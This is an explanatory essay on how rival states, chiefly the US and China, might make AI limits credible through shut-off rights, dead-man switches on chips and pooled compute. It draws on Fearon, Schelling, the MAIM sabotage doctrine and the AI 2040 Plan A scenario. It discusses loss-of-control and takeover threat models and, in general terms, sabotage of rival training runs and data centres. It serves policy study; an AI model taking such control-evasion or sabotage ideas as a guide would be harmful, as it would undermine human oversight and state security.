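# Shut-off rights and shared computing power as guarantees between rival states

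## Why promises about AI are hard to trust, and where compute comes in

Shut-off rights and shared computing power are two proposed ways for rival states to make their promises about artificial intelligence believable. Under an agreed shut-off right, one state, or a body that several states run, can disable AI hardware on another state's side. Under shared computing power, the states own or operate the hardware together. Both are meant for governments that want to limit dangerous AI development but do not trust each other to keep to the limits. The main case is the United States and China.

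Suppose the two governments agree that neither will let AI systems design and train their own successors without close human direction. Both sign because they fear that such training could produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Six months later, an American analyst studies a satellite photograph of a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. The cooling fans are running, but the photograph doesn't show whether the chips are answering customers' questions or doing the forbidden training. A Chinese analyst with a photograph of a site in Tennessee has the same problem. Neither has any evidence of cheating, and each has to advise a leader who would suffer badly from wrongly trusting the other side.

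### The commitment problem

Political scientists call it a commitment problem when two parties would both gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it once breaking it becomes advantageous. The problem can arise even if both are sincere when they sign. If each government would most like to continue while the other stops, and would least like to be the only one to stop, then each learns very little from the other's promise to stop, because a government that meant to cheat would make the same promise.

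That ranking is open to dispute. A government that expected the forbidden training to end in disaster for everyone would rather have both sides stop than continue in secret itself. It would keep the deal as long as it was confident that the other side was keeping it too. The problem is then milder but doesn't disappear, because holding back alone is still the worst result, and a modest suspicion may be enough to make both sides resume training.

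Many treaties hold despite mistrust because the parties expect to deal with each other again. A state that cheats on tariffs this year can expect retaliation next year, so it mostly complies. AI weakens this deterrent. If AI systems do an increasing share of the research that produces better AI systems, a lead of a few months could grow instead of fading, and the cheated state might discover the breach only when it could no longer respond. It is uncertain how fast such a lead would grow, but the fear of it is enough to make promises harder to trust.

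In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They argued that the companies were close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would carry serious risks.

The fear of falling behind is also stated policy. President Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has argued that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". Someone who holds that view has reason to sign a limit only if democracies keep their lead under it, and a Chinese official who reads it has reason to suspect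 that any limit is designed to preserve that lead.

China and the United States may have somewhat different goals for AI. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, some Chinese companies talk about building AI with general human-level ability, but the country's policymakers and its industry as a whole care more about efficient models and getting AI adopted. If so, Beijing would give up less than Washington under a ban on the most advanced training and might find the ban easier to keep, though American officials would still have to believe this.

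### What compute is, and why it is easier to govern than software

Compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI, and the data centres that house them. An AI chip does huge numbers of simple multiplications at the same time. To train a large model, engineers link thousands of these chips with fast cabling and run them for weeks or months while the system adjusts its model weights, the numbers that make up the finished AI. Running the model afterwards also takes chips, and a great many if it has millions of users. A data centre supplies the building, electricity and cooling.

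Software and ideas are hard to control because they are easy to copy. Model weights fit on a few storage drives, and a thief can copy them without taking them from the owner. Once copies spread, nobody can recall them. A researcher can also carry a training method across a border in their head. Chips are easier to track because each one is a physical object in a single place. Very few factories can make advanced chips, so outsiders can use sales and production figures for a first estimate of how many exist, and inspectors can check serial numbers in person. Someone can also stop the hardware by cutting its power, wrecking its cooling or locking the chips themselves.

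Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, published a good example of counting from outside in November 2026. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a campus in Inner Mongolia built by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. They bought high-resolution satellite images and identified the type, size and number of cooling units on and around each building. From these they estimated how much heat the units could remove, and so how much electricity the computers inside could draw. They left out one of the campus's three zones because it had far fewer cooling towers than the others and was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. The remaining four buildings had room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. The images showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured ghosts around some of the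 fans, which suggested that the buildings were in use, though one of the four had yet to show signs of operation. To estimate the number of chips, they used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips were installed four months after they were sold.

Their estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together, these chips equal roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that measures computing power in Nvidia H100 chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak number of low-precision operations per second by the H100's. By Epoch AI's figures, a 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5.

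When policing a treaty this way, the margin of error matters as much as the estimate. Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a fourfold range, for one of the most prominent AI sites in China, whose owner was publishing documents about it. A government that wanted to keep hidden compute, meaning AI chips outside any agreed inspection and shut-off arrangements, would publish nothing and might scatter the chips among ordinary-looking buildings. Counting chips also doesn't show how they are used. ChinaTalk complains that the US government cannot know how China is using compute without something like a duty on suppliers to identify their customers. Compute is easier to govern than software, but it is still hard to govern.

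Better training methods also weaken limits on compute. As researchers learn to train equally capable systems with fewer chips, a limit that was tight when the parties signed it becomes loose, and a hidden stock of chips that was once too small to matter may become significant.

### How much compute each side has

The United States is far ahead in AI computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. It expected the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of US economic output. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese companies in the field, plans to spend a little over $53 billion across three years, according to Brookings.

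The comparison of single sites is starker. The world's largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 14 times the computing capacity of Horinger, which implies more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents. They also estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, those chips would total about 690,000, well short of Colossus 2 alone. Only two other Chinese data centres that they reviewed seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

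Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028 (*Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its directory of data centres). The larger obstacle for China is the supply of chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is weaker. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips depend on) in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

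None of these figures is a clean comparison of the two countries. Nvidia sells to much of the world, China's stock includes foreign chips, and Chinese firms have rented computing power in data centres abroad, which a count by location would attribute to other countries. The general picture of an American lead is still reliable enough, and it affects any bargain. A right for each side to shut down all of the other's hardware would put far more American hardware at risk than Chinese. Under a freeze at present levels, China would have to accept its inferior position as permanent. American negotiators could tolerate a small amount of Chinese cheating more easily than Chinese negotiators could tolerate American cheating, provided that the dangerous kind of training needs a site the size of Colossus and could not run on one the size of Horinger.

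### Two ways to back a promise with compute

Shut-off rights rely on the fact that a promise is easier to believe when breaking it would hurt the party that made it. Each state lets the other, or a joint body, acquire the power to disable some or all of its compute, under terms both have accepted in advance. The chips become a hostage, something valuable that a party places in another's power and stands to lose if it breaks its promise. If Washington discovers forbidden training in Inner Mongolia, it has an agreed way to stop the machines and need not choose between a protest and a missile. Beijing has the same power over machines in Tennessee. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes the most thorough version, in which each side could destroy the other's new compute.

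With shared compute, rival states build or run a facility together, so that neither can use it for a forbidden purpose without the other's staff noticing, or without the other's consent. The modest version is a jointly trusted data centre, whose results both states can rely on even though they distrust each other. It might, for example, test a model for dangerous abilities without either side having to take the other's word for the outcome. The ambitious version is a pooled-compute project, in which an international organisation owns the chips and develops advanced AI on them for all its members. A member that left would lose its share of something it had helped to pay for. Most plans for pooled compute are designed for allies and apply only partly to rivals.

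Shut-off rights and shared compute go beyond inspection, which arms control specialists usually call verification. Verification means checking that the other side is doing what it agreed to do, and much of the current policy work stops there. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, funding research on verification, and having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's help. These measures would shorten the time between a breach and its discovery, but they don't settle how to respond. Sanctions are slow, resuming the race defeats the purpose of the deal, and an attack could start a war. A shut-off right provides a response agreed in advance. Shared compute removes some of the opportunity to breach the deal, because no single government has ever controlled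 the hardware.

Neither arrangement replaces inspection, though. A right to switch off declared data centres does not affect undeclared ones, and a joint facility does not stop a member from training in secret elsewhere. Both also give keyholders, meaning states or bodies whose consent is needed to keep compute running or to shut it down, a power that inspectors lack. A mistaken or malicious inspector can file a false report, but a keyholder could cut off the computing that a rival's economy depends on.

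### Where the diplomacy stands

Official talks are still far from any of this. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a standing AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical wording side by side. Both versions promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI", and it schedules the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November.

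The channel invites comparison with the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for its use, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, and that analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. A hotline has some value for a shut-off arrangement, since two governments able to disable each other's data centres would need a way to ask about a suspicious signal before acting on it.

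Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview the next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes only a general line from Xi about guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control.

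On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a wider international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

China's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention shut-off rights or shared compute. Neither does the full Chinese list of results from September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is item seven. In both texts, the governments commit to talking about AI, but neither gives the other any control over its compute.

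Washington already exerts one-sided power over Chinese compute by refusing to sell China some chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The best chip China may buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent said few Chinese orders for it were coming in as the country builds up its own industry. The more of its compute China makes at home, the less Washington can achieve by refusing to sell, and the more any American hold over Chinese data centres would depend on Beijing's consent.

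## How a hostage, a veto or a pooled asset makes a promise credible

A government that gives a rival the means to disable its data centres deliberately makes itself weaker. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how doing so can help a party make a believable promise. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. Nobody wants a lawsuit, but a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because its partners would have no remedy if it cheated them. Rival states have no court above them, so they have to find other ways to make themselves vulnerable if they break a promise.

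### Why rivals miss bargains that both would prefer

War destroys things that both sides value, so some division of whatever they are fighting over should leave both better off than a war would. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), found two convincing reasons why leaders miss such bargains. Each side hides how strong and determined it is, because bluffing can bring better terms. Even when neither side is hiding anything, a commitment problem can prevent a bargain.

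He illustrated this with two gunslingers who have no effective sheriff to protect them. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers a truce to a gunfight. Both would gladly agree to a truce, but neither can trust it, because the one who gets shot cannot retaliate.

Fearon's analysis of shifting power is closer to an AI race. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's share at 90% of this year's. A war today would be an even gamble, but from next year the rising state would win with probability 0.8. War costs the declining state 1. (The equations are Fearon's and the numbers are invented.) An even split for ever would be worth 5 to each state, while fighting now would be worth only 4 to the declining one, so both prefer the split. But the rising state cannot bind itself to it. Once it is stronger it can demand nine-tenths, and the other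 will give in because fighting would by then be no better. Even if the rising state gave up the whole prize in the first year, peace would be worth just 1.9 to the declining state, so it fights now. In general it fights when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight it gives to next year.

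The declining state in this example fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack. Powell (2006) argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie all the commitment problems that Fearon described. Superintelligence could cause a very large shift, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that this creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence.

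Fearon also pointed out that the rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the source of its new strength, since that removes the other state's reason to attack. In the example, if the rising state could hold its later chance of winning at one half, peace would be worth up to 4.6 to the declining state, more than the 4 it would get from war. Fearon saw something like this in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Chips are easier to hand over than most sources of national strength.

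A concession can give the state that receives it more bargaining power. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A shut-off right carries the same danger, because its holder can bargain harder over everything else. Fearon's work suggests that the danger is greatest when a large concession is made all at once. Schelling recommended instalments for a similar reason. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, they can take turns paying small sums, so that neither risks more than one payment. Rivals could likewise put a few data centres at a time under a shut-off right.

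### Hostage, veto and pooled asset

Three devices can replace the missing court, and proposals for AI often combine them.

A party that has given a hostage can still cheat, but it then risks losing something valuable that the other side holds. According to *The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World*, the Helvetii gave hostages to the Sequani in 58 BC to guarantee that they would do no harm while crossing Sequani land, and the Sequani gave hostages to guarantee safe passage. Caesar then used the agreement as a pretext to intervene, so a pact between two parties may alarm a third. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, observed that hostages don't have to be moved. Once two countries can each destroy the other's cities, and neither can prevent it by striking first, each holds the other's population hostage at home.

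A veto prevents a party from doing the forbidden thing without the other's cooperation. Schelling's examples are partners who tear a treasure map in half, or who agree that one will carry the gun and the other the ammunition. Neither partner has to punish the other for going alone, because neither can succeed that way.

A pooled asset is one that the parties own or run together, so that none of them has its own to race with. It is a stronger form of the transfer that Fearon described. A member can still leave, but it would take little with it that would help it win the race.

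One way to tell a hostage from a veto is to ask what happens if a state cheats and its rival does nothing. The cheating fails under a veto but succeeds with a hostage, because someone has to decide to impose the penalty. An ordinary off switch on a data centre is therefore a hostage. A dead-man switch, a lock that stops a chip working unless fresh permission keeps arriving, is a veto, because the machines stop if the rival does nothing. It can also serve as a hostage if withholding permission stops the owner's hospitals and banks from using their AI as well. The mutual destruction of new compute in *AI 2040: Plan A* relies on hostages.

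An asset is pooled only if a state that leaves the arrangement lacks enough chips of its own to do the forbidden training. Otherwise, the parties have built a joint project alongside the race without replacing it.

### What the holder does with a hostage

Once a party has handed over a hostage, the holder has to behave well too. The economist Oliver Williamson studied this in commercial contracts. His *Credible Commitments* (1983) distinguished commitments, which support an exchange, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage over a rival. He developed the idea further in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

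In his model, a supplier has to buy specialised equipment before knowing whether the customer will want the goods. Suppose the equipment costs 10 and has no other use, making the goods costs another 30, and their value to the customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the customer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge 50 to break even, and the customer cancels half the time. If the customer instead posts a hostage worth 10, which the supplier keeps if the order is cancelled, the price drops to 40 and the customer cancels only 30% of the time. The customer's average gain rises from 12.5 to 14.5, so it profits from giving the hostage.

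That result requires the supplier to value the hostage as much as the customer does. If the hostage is worthless to the supplier, it doesn't compensate the supplier for a cancelled order, and the customer's gain falls to about 10.8, less than with no hostage.

But a holder who values a hostage may want to keep it. Williamson worried that a supplier might contrive a breach to do so, for example by withholding information or doing the bare minimum until the deal collapsed. He advised that a king who loves two daughters equally, and has to send one only to show that he is a good risk, should send the ugly one, because the holder would be less tempted to keep her.

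For rivals in AI, the temptation to seize a hostage matters much more than the compensation it would provide, because no quantity of confiscated chips would make up for a rival's superintelligence. A hostage that stops working is therefore safer than one that changes hands. It is still not entirely safe, because in a race each side gains a little whenever the other's computers are shut off, regardless of who was at fault.

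### An illustrative model

The conditions for a credible shut-off right fit into a small model. It is illustrative only: the numbers are invented, and it treats each government as a single decision-maker who knows its own costs. Start with the state that might cheat. It keeps the deal if

G < p × C

where G is its average gain from cheating, p is the chance that the other side catches it and shuts it down, and C is the value of the compute it would then lose. If C is 100 and p is 0.6, the expected loss is 60. The state keeps the deal when cheating would bring it 50 and breaks it when cheating would bring 80.

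A shutdown may also stop the forbidden project, and then G also depends on p. Suppose a successful secret project is worth 500 but succeeds only if nobody interrupts it. With p at 0.6, the average gain from trying is 200, far above the expected loss of 60. The state holds back only if p exceeds five in six. So if a government believes that superintelligence would decide the whole contest, the prospect of losing some data centres will not restrain it much unless it expects that the other side will almost certainly catch it in time.

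The holder of the switch has its own calculation. Let D be the harm that a justified shutdown prevents, L the holder's loss from retaliation, A its gain from an opportunistic shutdown, and q its confidence that cheating has really occurred. It acts on a suspected violation only if qD is greater than L. It abstains from abuse only if A is less than L. Both have to be true, which gives

A < L < qD

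Retaliation therefore has to hurt enough to prevent abuse, but not so much that the holder never dares to use the switch properly. Take D as 200 and A as 30:

| Holder's confidence (q) | Expected harm prevented (qD) | Levels of L that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 180 | between 30 and 180 |
| 0.5 | 100 | between 30 and 100 |
| 0.25 | 50 | between 30 and 50 |
| 0.1 | 20 | none |

As the evidence weakens, the range shrinks, and it disappears when confidence falls below 0.15 (A divided by D). Any retaliation severe enough to prevent abuse would then also deter the holder from acting on a real violation, so the threat is empty and the other side can work that out.

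Raising L discourages abuse, but it can also weaken the deterrent against cheating, because the holder then needs more evidence before it shuts anything down. Suppose that when a state cheats, its rival ends up 90% confident four times in ten, 40% confident three times in ten, and 10% confident the rest of the time. If L is 50, the holder acts whenever it is more than 25% confident, which is 70% of the time, and the cheating state's expected loss is 70. If L is 100, the holder must be more than 50% confident, so it acts only 40% of the time and the expected loss falls to 40. A state that would gain 50 by cheating therefore keeps the deal when L is 50 and breaks it when L is 100, although it has the same compute at risk in both cases.

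### Hard cases

A hostage may deter very little if its holder would like to keep it, or at least to see it destroyed. It still counts as a hostage, since the giver loses something by breaking the deal, but deterrence depends on the difference between what happens to a cheat and what happens to a state that complies. If the holder shuts down cheats 60% of the time and compliant states 20% of the time, through error or greed, cheating adds only 40 percentage points to the risk. With compute worth 100, the deterrent is 40, not 60. If both chances are the same, the hostage gives a state no reason to comply.

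If each country could shut down all of the other's compute, the United States would be putting up a far more valuable hostage than China. The deal could still work, because each country has to stand to lose more than it would gain by cheating, but the two hostages don't have to be equal in value. The imbalance matters more for the risk that a country abuses its shut-off right. China would gain more than the United States from an opportunistic shutdown, so it would take a greater fear of retaliation to restrain it.

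The side that receives a hostage also can't easily judge how much the giver values it. Schelling noted that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he doesn't secretly dislike her. Similarly, a state can count the chips it could shut off without knowing how much their loss would hurt its rival, whose government may resent its big technology companies or have hidden compute to fall back on.

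If Washington could disable Chinese data centres and Beijing had nothing comparable, China's promise would have some backing and America's would have none. Schelling thought such one-sided hostages could still be worth having, since in many situations a unilateral promise is better than none. But the side without a switch also has fewer ways to retaliate, which lowers L and makes it more tempting for the other side to abuse its switch. A switch that Washington had hidden in chips it sold to China would not be a hostage by the definition above, because China would have placed nothing in America's power. A penalty that China didn't know about also could not make its promises more believable.

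### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think that rivals can restrain each other without any such agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a rival close to superintelligence could lose control of the system, which may kill everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. A threatened state therefore has good reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. If all major powers understand this, none can expect to complete a bid for dominance undisturbed.

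Attacks can escalate in steps. Spies first read a laboratory's messages, then hackers or bribed insiders quietly spoil a training run, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling and power, missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. Data centres are difficult to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundreds of billions (presumably of dollars), and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and traitors. They conclude that MAIM is already the default and requires only a shared recognition of the situation, not lengthy treaty negotiations.

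They do want governments to maintain the standoff. They say states should spell out the escalation ladder in advance, avoid fortifying their data centres, and accept inspections so that nobody bombs a data centre running ordinary chatbots. Their precedent for leaving data centres exposed is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their own defences to stay vulnerable to each other. Near the end, they list "joint off-switches" as something that would make the standoff more stable, which begins to turn sabotage deterrence into a shut-off right.

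By Schelling's reasoning, MAIM is itself an exchange of hostages, since each side can attack the other's data centres. But neither side has agreed to the exchange, set terms for it or given the other access, and each will treat any use of the threat as an attack.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps with no obvious point at which to strike. A state may also fail to see the dangerous work, or may destroy a data centre only to find that the training has moved elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney also worry about escalation, noting that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation,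 and if Washington expects them to, the threat of sabotage no longer deters it.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that chips and data centres are poor indicators of progress because better algorithms can matter just as much. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 with a strong model built at comparatively low cost. Work spread over many laboratories is hard to follow, and a breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it. Washington might mistake chips stockpiled for a national cloud service for part of a sprint to superintelligence and attack them, or it might overlook a new design and lose the race. Spying can also provoke the crisis it is supposed to prevent, because an agent who measures a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

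In the model, the observation problem is a low q and the escalation problem is a high L. Each narrows the range in which the threat is believable, and together they can eliminate it.

Defenders of MAIM have answered some of these criticisms. In the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone who refers to the paper's authors as "we" proposes drawing a definite red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The commenter argues that such a project would probably take months, which leaves time to notice and disrupt it. Another commenter concedes that nuclear deterrence is much more stable than MAIM but says the critics overstate the difficulties. This commenter argues that the gap between the two sides threatens a state, so stealing a rival's model weights could count as sabotage because it narrows the gap. They also think states should deliberately stay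 vulnerable, for instance by keeping their compute in a few large sites. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether it complies. They call the idea speculative, and AI Frontiers' commentator objects that deterrence should not depend on tools that do not yet exist.

The red line helps answer the complaint that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. It helps less with observation, because someone still has to get inside a data centre to learn what its chips are doing. Stealing the weights is less violent than a missile strike, but it leaves two governments with a dangerous system and does not reduce the risk that one of them loses control of it.

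Quiet sabotage is also a poor warning because its target may not recognize it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives saboteurs cover and limits the diplomatic damage. That secrecy prevents escalation, but an engineer who blames a software bug will fix the bug and try again.

### What consent would change

Agreed access would be the most direct way to raise q. Inspectors and instruments inside a data centre can detect things that satellites can't, and their presence isn't a provocation if the host has invited them.

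The terms can also tie the penalty to visible acts. Schelling advised that a threat should concern overt acts and leave little room for judgement, even if the acts are harmless in themselves. For example, the law might punish carrying a weapon because its use is harder to catch in time. A compute agreement could forbid linking more than a set number of chips, or turning away an inspector. Either is easier to establish than an intention to build superintelligence.

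Penalties under an agreement can also be smaller. Schelling thought that a man who means to kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. A missile strike can't be divided into small punishments, but the holder of a shut-off right could switch off one building for a week and wait for an explanation, a penalty it might actually use.

The largest change may be to retaliation. A saboteur can expect much the same response whether or not its suspicions were right, but a treaty can require the owner to accept a justified shutdown and allow severe reprisals for an abusive one. If D is 200 in the model, and retaliation harms the holder by 10 when the cheating is real and by 100 when it isn't, the holder acts once it is a little over one-third sure of cheating. If retaliation harmed it by 100 in every case, it would have to be more than half sure. Both versions protect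 equally well against abuse, provided the truth comes out afterwards and governments respond as they said they would.

Consent also makes vetoes and pooled assets possible, since both exist only if the owner agrees to them. A saboteur can wreck a rival's project but cannot gain a say in whether it starts or a share in owning it.

The owner can withdraw its agreement. A government with the chips on its territory can send the inspectors home and order its engineers to remove the switches. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspection, and that threat would remain if the arrangement broke down. The rival would at least know that the deal was over, without having to guess from photographs of cooling fans. It would then have to decide whether to attack, and the risk of escalation would be as high as MAIM's critics fear.

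## Mutually assured compute destruction

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a deal between the United States and China could well collapse, and he and his colleagues have designed one with that in mind. *AI 2040* (July 2026), subtitled *Plan A*, presents the deal in a year-by-year scenario. It is a recommendation, whereas the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast of a race that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In Plan A, the two governments prevent an "intelligence explosion", meaning runaway progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

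### The terms of the deal

The deal begins in 2029 with a roughly six-month halt to new training, as Kokotajlo explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. During the halt, engineers refit existing data centres so that they can answer customers' questions but can't run big training jobs. Construction begins on new sites where outsiders can watch the research.

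The governments also have to get control of the chips, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post whose author wrote parts of the scenario, explains how. The few companies that design AI chips, and the few factories that can make them, are all in the United States, China or countries strongly influenced by one of them. The two governments would order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides would watch the factories. Officials would trace the chips already sold and move them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side's auditors could enter. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to get ready.

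Once training resumes, companies have to publish how they train their models and what their research computers are doing, but they can keep the model weights private. There is no global regulator, so each country regulates its own companies while the others monitor them and raise objections. In the 2030s, AI progress pauses again at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then help researchers work out how to make smarter AIs safe.

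Each side must also be able to destroy the compute that the other has built since the deal. The proposal is to use chips with dead-man switches that the rival controls, and to build new data centres in third countries (American ones in Mongolia, Chinese ones in Canada), where the rival could seize them with less risk of a wider war. But each country keeps some compute in "cold storage", out of the other's reach, in about the amount it had before the deal.

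Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes the arrangement as a version of MAIM, though here each owner consents to it.

### Why let compute grow at all?

The case for making the new chips destructible has four steps:

1. Compute keeps growing while the slowdown lasts.
2. If the deal collapsed, the resumed race would therefore run faster than the one it interrupted.
3. Destroying everything built since the deal would return both sides to where they began.
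4. Since both sides know this, neither gains by leaving.

Plan A lets compute keep growing by design. The alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and allow slow improvements in software instead. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* favours starting that way, because if the deal broke down, the racers would first have to build the chips, which takes time. It also argues that a ban on building is easier to undo than a building boom, since governments could add chips later, whereas reversing a boom would mean demolishing hugely valuable property.

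Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours several reasons for preferring that the stock of chips grow. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm the way they can wreck a data centre. He suspects that running more copies of a familiar kind of AI adds only a little risk, while the methods that keep it under control may fail on new kinds. The safest methods may also use more compute. If a safe design needs ten times as much as an unsafe one, a world that is building chips quickly can supply the difference in a year or two, while a world with a fixed stock has to slow down tenfold. The extra chips would also make people richer.

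He nonetheless called the software-first version "a very reasonable alternative" and said he would be very happy with it. So a slowdown would not have to include the growth that makes mutual destruction necessary in this plan.

### How much faster a second race would run

In Kokotajlo's example, companies stop in 2029, when they are one year from superintelligence. If the deal fails in 2033, they might be only a month away, because they would resume with far more chips.

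The authors estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, according to Forethought. Suppose the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, and that the explosion would have taken a year with the chips that existed when the deal began:

| Years since the deal | World's compute (1 at the start) | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 27 weeks |
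| 3 | 16 | 8 weeks |
| 4 | 39 | 4 weeks |
| 5 | 98 | 2 weeks |

In the scenario, compute at first grows faster than this, about fivefold a year. Forethought calculates that it rises about a hundredfold by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. That would make the explosion 25 times faster in 2033 and some 600 times faster in 2040, when a year's progress would take less than a day.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that compute is not the only input, because some steps, such as a week-long experiment, take a fixed time however many chips are available. The objection matters a great deal for the most extreme figures. If ten weeks of the original year were unavoidable waiting, the explosion would take nearly 12 weeks with 98 times the compute, instead of two, and no further growth in compute could get it below ten. The second race would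 still take much less than a year, but the other side would have time to notice and argue about it.

Software adds to the danger. Under the plan, companies may research new methods but must publish them, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. A state that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try.

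How much this should count against the plan depends on what would happen without it. Forethought points out that if an ordinary race were almost certain to kill everyone, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent an explosion, a building boom followed by a collapse could cause the disaster the deal was meant to prevent.

### Hidden compute

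The authors estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the method, most AI chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which use entire power plants' worth of electricity and are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. Kokotajlo gives a similar figure for a slightly different quantity, saying that around 99% of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centres owned by big companies.

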